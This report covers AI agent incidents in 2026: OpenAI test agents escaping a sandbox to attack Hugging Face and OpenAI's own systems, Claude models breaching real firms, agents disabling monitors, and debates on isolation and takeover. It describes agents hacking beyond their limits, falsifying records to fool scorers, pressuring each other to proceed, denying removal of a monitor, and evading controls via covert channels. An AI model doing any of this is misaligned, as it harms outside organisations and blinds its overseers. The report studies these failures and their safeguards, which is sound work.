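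The published dates differ mostly because they cover different parts of the incident. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. It starts earlier because it includes a stage in which the agents set up a base on other companies' systems. Wijk and colleagues give both 7 and 8 July as the start of the tests, but the first runs they examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. This is correct counting from the end of the attack, but the agents had first got into Hugging Face's servers nine days before OpenAI learned of it.

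### Damage inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. From 9 July, some tried to replace trusted software with an altered version so that a later test would run it. They planted the altered version, but OpenAI found no evidence that it ever ran.

On 19 July, agents using another unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. From there they took control of a research cluster. Agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and may have exposed a small part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the whole cluster. It reports no effect on customer data or products.

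The keys stolen during the earlier runs were still there after those runs ended, so the second group of agents benefited from a break-in it had taken no part in.

### How good the evidence is

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made errors that took the investigators some time to notice. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, because agents using the same model had joined the attack.

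The number of messages also comes from a reconstruction. The main board contained about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, and the investigators pieced together more than 70,000 messages and files from 8 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used that board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, but the investigators believe this was a small minority of the traffic.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, supplied the data and could remove anything that was not public. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or anything after 13 July.

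In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of a method for fooling the scorer, but the investigators might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record. Neither OpenAI's account nor the investigators' explains the difference.

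### A box with a shared service

Most agents inside AI companies have wide access because somebody granted it, but OpenAI had put these agents in sandboxes. The incident is therefore evidence about how well sandboxes work, not about the dangers of wide access.

The agents got out without a human guard releasing them. They talked almost entirely to one another, and when one suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. However, a few agents requested and got permission to use restricted datasets, so somebody may have approved a request without knowing it came from an AI. Persuasion mattered much more between the agents themselves. One had written that it should not harm a real company's systems, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

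The weak point was the package service. Lampson's rule of total isolation would have forbidden it, though his more practical rule would have allowed it as a trusted program. OpenAI trusted the service, but the service was connected to the internet and had undiscovered flaws. All the agents shared it, so they could use it to reach each other as well as the outside world.

Some readers asked why OpenAI had not just disconnected the machines. It could presumably have loaded the necessary packages beforehand, though that would have been less convenient. The incident therefore doesn't show that a fully disconnected box would have failed. But OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated", and a single connection that made it more useful was enough to undo the isolation.

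The test environment was also poorly monitored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also found that giving a model the instructions and software from ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they might work less well in an unfamiliar one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test.

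The containment designs discussed earlier mostly concern a single AI. Here, an agent's work could outlast its run because it could pass its notes to another agent with more time left. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Wiping the first board stopped this collaboration only briefly. The research model had been in training while that board existed, so erasing the messages would not have removed anything the model had learned from using it.

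### Whether any weights left

Nobody has reported that any of OpenAI's weights left its computers during the incident. Breaking out of a sandbox does not by itself give an agent access to the weights, which are normally on other machines. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and closely related models. It later moved them to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them.

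However, OpenAI does not state in its report whether any copy had left before then. The agents had controlled one of its research clusters and read hundreds of secrets, and the outside investigators did not examine how far the break-in went. Self-exfiltration seems unlikely, but the public evidence does not rule it out. One writer argued after the attack that whenever an AI escapes from a sandbox, the company should have to prove to independent experts that no copy got out. That seems reasonable, because an undetected copy could keep running long after the company had repaired everything else.

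An agent might not need to copy its weights to keep running elsewhere. As another reader pointed out, it could copy its harness to an outside computer and use stolen credentials to run the model on OpenAI's own servers. ARC tested GPT-4 for a similar kind of copying in 2023. Shutting down the research model on 25 July would have stopped any copies that depended on it, but not copies that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

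### "More than 50% of the way"

OpenAI paused some of its training after the breach and calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, went further in a personal essay published the same week. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that people knew about six months earlier.

The earlier cases typically involved one agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked for days on general ways to defeat the scoring and cover their tracks. Cotra claims that this was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a takeover. She did not mean that a takeover had a 50% chance of happening.

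In Cotra's takeover scenario, agents first establish a lasting rogue deployment inside the AI company, then compromise the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps supplying computing power and building more capable models, which join the hidden group and help it hide and grow. As the company delegates more of its work, the group gains control of the company and its development of future models. Governments and armies may depend on the same AI systems by then, which could allow the group to seize power by force. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within six months, but not of the whole sequence.

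One reader listed ways AI might take power, such as advanced nanotechnology, a robot coup or biological weapons, and thought most would not be available that soon. This fairly challenges the end of the story but not the six-month forecast. The later steps depend on how much companies and governments hand over to AI, and the July incident provides very little evidence about that.

Another reader doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description. Perhaps the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task, and found that messages, concealment and hacking helped. If so, they would have no obvious reason to keep control of a company after the test. But this doesn't explain why some agents gave up their chance of passing to help the others, or why some gathered credentials without a clear plan for using them. A general habit of helping other agents could explain both. Such a habit is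 very different from wanting to run a company, though it would help a few agents that did want to.

The incident may also reflect OpenAI's precautions as much as its agents. Before the breach, OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. A rogue deployment that started in everyday work might therefore have faced more scrutiny than the July agents did.

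Cotra's best reply is that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. She thinks they easily could have if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. Nobody has tested that, and agents that had to stay hidden could hardly have exchanged 70,000 messages through a service that their traffic had already crashed once. But OpenAI took eight days to notice anything wrong after its agents first broke into Hugging Face, even though they made little effort to hide, which makes the first step on her route seem plausible. The "more than 50%" is much harder to assess, because the remaining steps require agents to keep a shared goal for months and hide it from people, and the July agents did neither.

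## Other incidents of 2026 and the return to tighter isolation

The agents that broke into Hugging Face first had to escape a sandbox. In most of the other incidents that AI companies reported in 2026, the agent faced fewer barriers because someone had mistakenly connected a test to the internet or deliberately given the agent access. The table sorts the best-documented cases by setting.

| Setting | Date in 2026 | Developer and model | Intended limits | What happened | Who noticed or reported it |
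|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that leaked | 20 September | OpenAI, unreleased research model | Training without internet access | The agent put questions to a public chatbot | OpenAI's automatic monitor, within 15 minutes |
| Test connected by mistake | From April | Anthropic, three Claude models | Simulated targets, no internet | The models broke into three real organisations | Anthropic, in a review that began on 23 July |
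| Test connected by mistake | Disclosed by September | Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No internet | The model entered an outsider's system and read a user's personal information | Anthropic reported it |
| Test connected by mistake | By 29 July | OpenAI, unnamed model | Simulated target, no internet | The model broke into a real website | Irregular, the company running the test |
| Access granted | Before 20 July | OpenAI, model for very long tasks | Results to go only to the company's Slack | The model posted them on a public website | OpenAI, during monitored internal use |
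| Access granted | 25 to 28 July | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks only on simulated networks, with internet access for tools | 19 actions went beyond the test | The British government's testers |
| Access granted | Early October | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary programming under monitoring | Two agents weakened the monitoring | OpenAI reported it |
| Access granted (probably) | Some weeks before 18 November | OpenAI, unnamed agent | No copying of email to unauthorised people | The agent wrote scripts to do this but never ran them | OpenAI reported it |

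There were many more incidents than these. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI systems acting outside people's control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. This was slightly more than the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Since the count depends on what people report, the publicity about Hugging Face may have raised it.

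Pistillo and colleagues call the year's incidents the first real cases of "bounded" loss of control, meaning events that could do great damage but that people can still contain. The label fits the Hugging Face attack, but it seems too strong for some cases in the table, in which the agent achieved nothing.

### The leak of 20 September

In September OpenAI was training a research model in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the model had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When the supplied search tool returned nothing useful, the model tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found that the service for looking up website addresses was forwarding its requests outside the environment, and it used this route to question a public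 chatbot.

The leak was narrow, and the agent apparently used it only to get help with its task. OpenAI's response is more worrying. In August the company had published a rule for such cases in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Under this rule, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

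In this incident, mentioned earlier, a reviewer took up the alert promptly but the run continued for almost two and a half hours, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. The run should have stopped automatically. OpenAI easily met its target for noticing the problem but missed its deadline for stopping the run by well over an hour. In June, staff had also looked into an alert about the hacking test and let the test continue.

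OpenAI has since blocked this route in two independent places and says it will not resume training that model.

### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic started to check whether Claude had ever done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, which belonged to three incidents, Claude had broken into real organisations.

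That is about one run in 23,500, but the figure doesn't measure how Claude usually behaves when it finds an open connection, because in many of the runs it may never have found one or had any reason to look. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude reached the internet, which Anthropic doesn't give.

In all three incidents, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data by attacking a fictional target. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers, had supplied the test environment. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

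Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems and extracted credentials, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised in all four runs that the systems were real but continued, in two cases because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Hindustan Times also reports that the model deleted records, a claim that is not in Anthropic's July account.

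Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, expecting a fictional company to install it. It needed an email account to do this, and tried to obtain money for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package would not be acceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

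An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and points out that the newest model was the one that stopped. It also warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend. Critics reply that a well-aligned model should have stopped and told someone as soon as it realised where it was.

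The critics seem right about Opus 4.7, which had enough information to stop. The other two cases are harder to judge, since a false belief explains much of what those models did. Those two cases also suggest that telling a model its targets are fake is a poor safety measure. If tests regularly include realistic but invented companies, a model has some reason to assume that the next realistic company is invented too. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

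OpenAI had the same problem with the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test there, after a fictional target's name again happened to match a real one. The model found credentials on the site and used them to operate it. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that models from at least three AI companies breached real organisations during tests, and that three of these companies shared one contractor. A single mistake by that contractor could have exposed all three companies, so their incidents are not independent evidence that several developers' models are dangerous.

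Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed a breach. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne told TNW that there may be other victims nobody knows about. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. By late August no European authority had said publicly that a company had notified it of any of these incidents, and it was not clear that they met the Act's definition of a serious incident.

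### Agents that went beyond their access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, gave agents internet access in a test that began on 25 July so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack, but not what they could use the internet for. AISI later identified this omission as a possible cause of what followed.

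It found 19 actions that went beyond the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The attack did not work, and none of this was necessary for the task. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour.

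Another AISI result better shows how often agents break the rules in such tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These rates are much higher than Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 because AISI counted attempts of any seriousness, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins to real organisations.

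The best-described case from a company's own research appears in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It involved a model that could work on a problem for days and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave the model a public challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. But the challenge's instructions asked entrants to submit results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and used it to submit its work publicly.

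This incident could also go under leaky sandboxes, since the model got around restrictions that should have stopped it. But its work was real research, and it had a legitimate way to deliver the results. Earlier models had stopped when they hit the same restrictions.

OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it, and six successive records built on its idea. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same challenge, found the submission, used the method and credited it. A discovery by an unreleased model from one company had reached a competitor's model within a short time, without any transfer of weights.

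In another task, the long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for using a secret credential, the model disguised the credential and continued, telling the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps could produce a result nobody would have approved. The company paused internal access to the model, built a monitor that follows the whole session and can interrupt it, and then restored limited access.

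OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small number of earlier incidents. It caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. In one of the missed incidents, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine it was using, and failed only because the command timed out. On 20 July, OpenAI announced that it had seen no serious evasion since restoring access. The same day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that other agents had saved.

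Clubic reports two cases from early October in which agents disabled monitoring during ordinary programming work. A GPT-6.1 Sol agent turned off alerts to OpenAI's security team, and a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitoring module. When a user asked about this, the Astra agent denied having removed an active monitor. According to OpenAI, both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions about the code as permission to weaken them. An engineer could make the same mistake while tidying up a program, but it is more serious when an agent makes it, because the alerts are there to catch the agent's mistakes.

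The last case in the table came to light on 18 November. After a reset of its context (the text it works from), an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them or sent anything. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from a safety measure, training the model to resist prompt injection, but is not sure. It would also be useful to know why the agent did not run the scripts.

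### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. One reason was that OpenAI thought Astra, then unreleased, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks.

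Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. In mid-August it appeared to disagree with OpenAI about whether to stop more than such tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its risk report. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the pause affected unreleased models and lasted several weeks. The two companies therefore differed less in practice than they had seemed to in August.

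The September leak led OpenAI to pause again, this time halting both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier (most advanced) models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Work resumed on 1 October.

### Training on a stored copy of the web

On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Most of its tests are offline too. OpenAI built an "offline world", a large indexed collection of saved web pages, where agents can practise searching and using websites. Agents there have browsers and programming tools, and can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised.

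Most news reports present the new policy as a reaction to September, but it is partly a repair of isolation that had just failed. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says that the September model found its way outside "this offline world", so at least part of the system already existed.

OpenAI used the pause to look for other gaps. It gave teams of agents the code and settings of isolated copies of its own infrastructure and told them to break out. They escaped from virtual machines, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a way to send messages between supposedly separate agents by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. Lampson described this kind of covert channel in 1973.

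The offline environment still has some connections, because people have to run and monitor the experiments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept links for measurements, logging and authentication. Its agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses they found in almost every one of these services. The company says it has fixed these weaknesses, and that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and invisible to its monitors. Routes that were difficult to exploit or visible to the monitors may still have existed, and a visible route is safe only if somebody stops the run in time.

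Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses in the safeguards it relies on, but the reviewers said in October that they had not checked the fixes.

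Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to Clubic.

OpenAI had therefore resumed frontier training by the start of December, but offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training will stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Anthropic's pause was over, and the company's newest restriction was the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on making later models more capable.

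Neither company has returned to boxing as a general practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from 18 November, lists sandboxes under research and lists alignment tests and close monitoring under internal deployment. The agents that write the company's code and run its experiments still need access to its systems. The two October agents that weakened their monitoring were doing that kind of work.

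### The argument over isolation

Many people outside the companies think the obvious solution is to disconnect the machines. In September, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten comments telling him to do so. He replied that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Each of them may have a good reason to add a connection. That explains why isolation is hard to maintain, but it doesn't show that every connection has to lead to the internet. A month later, OpenAI announced that its frontier training could do without live internet access.

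The case for strict separation is strongest when a company removes a model's safeguards and asks it to attack things in a test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that letting a model loose on the internet has a "blast radius" and might affect people's lives if something went wrong. He was speaking generally, not about Hugging Face.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, disagrees. He argues that measuring what a model can do requires conditions as close as possible to an actual attack, including internet access. TNW points out that Irregular is not a neutral party, since its own misconfigured tests let models onto the internet. A test connected to the internet would look less like a mistake if controlled access became normal.

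The argument still has some force, because a developer that tests its model only against simulated networks might underestimate the model's abilities and release it with weak safeguards. But the AISI test shows that deliberate access needs careful limits too, because an agent allowed to download tools can also open accounts and run servers. As a compromise, testers could allow access to only a short list of outside sites and watch the connection during the test. A realistic test did not require any of the three main mistakes at Irregular and AISI, which were a connection nobody had checked, logs nobody was watching, and unclear instructions.

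In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that control can work at all. He argues that people can never state a goal completely, so a capable agent may always achieve it in a way they didn't want. He also thinks American companies are at most a few months ahead. Smaller models with better harnesses can match theirs, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that rivals them, is free for anyone to download and run without guardrails. He concludes that it is futile to restrict access to models, control exports, require kill switches or pause research, and that governments should make sure defenders have the best AI available.

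Most of this concerns who can get hold of a powerful model, and Schneier's list of futile measures doesn't include a company's sandboxes around its own agents. The existence of Kimi K3 is no reason for OpenAI to leave a test connected to the internet. A research agent also has legitimate access to the company's code, chips and future models, which an outside attacker lacks. Better defences at Hugging Face might well have stopped the July attack, but they would not have protected OpenAI's own research cluster.

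His example of a defender without good tools is also open to dispute. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help analyse the attack because the safeguards on American frontier models blocked the work. One commentator objected that it could have applied for access beforehand through programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Defence and isolation can support each other. OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses, while attacking the company's sandboxes. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them, which protected many systems unrelated to AI research.

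### What isolation costs

No company has published a measurement of how much isolation slows its research. OpenAI says only that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, but this figure does not measure the slowdown from isolation, because the pauses covered different work, other research continued, and part of the time went into building protections that OpenAI will not have to build again.

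The one percentage that OpenAI published, 20%, is easy to misread. According to OpenAI's own post, it is the extra computing needed for monitoring, as a share of the computing used to run the monitored models. If running the agents took half the computing in a training run, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. Fortune (2026) reports less specifically that the new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. A sandbox without a monitor would not need this extra computing, though it would have other drawbacks.

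Complete separation would probably be much more expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them, "in Iowa or wherever". He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden on a company that did it alone. OpenAI avoided most of that burden by isolating the models while its researchers continue to control experiments remotely. This only works if the remaining connections are secure, and OpenAI's own agents had just found weaknesses in nearly all of them.
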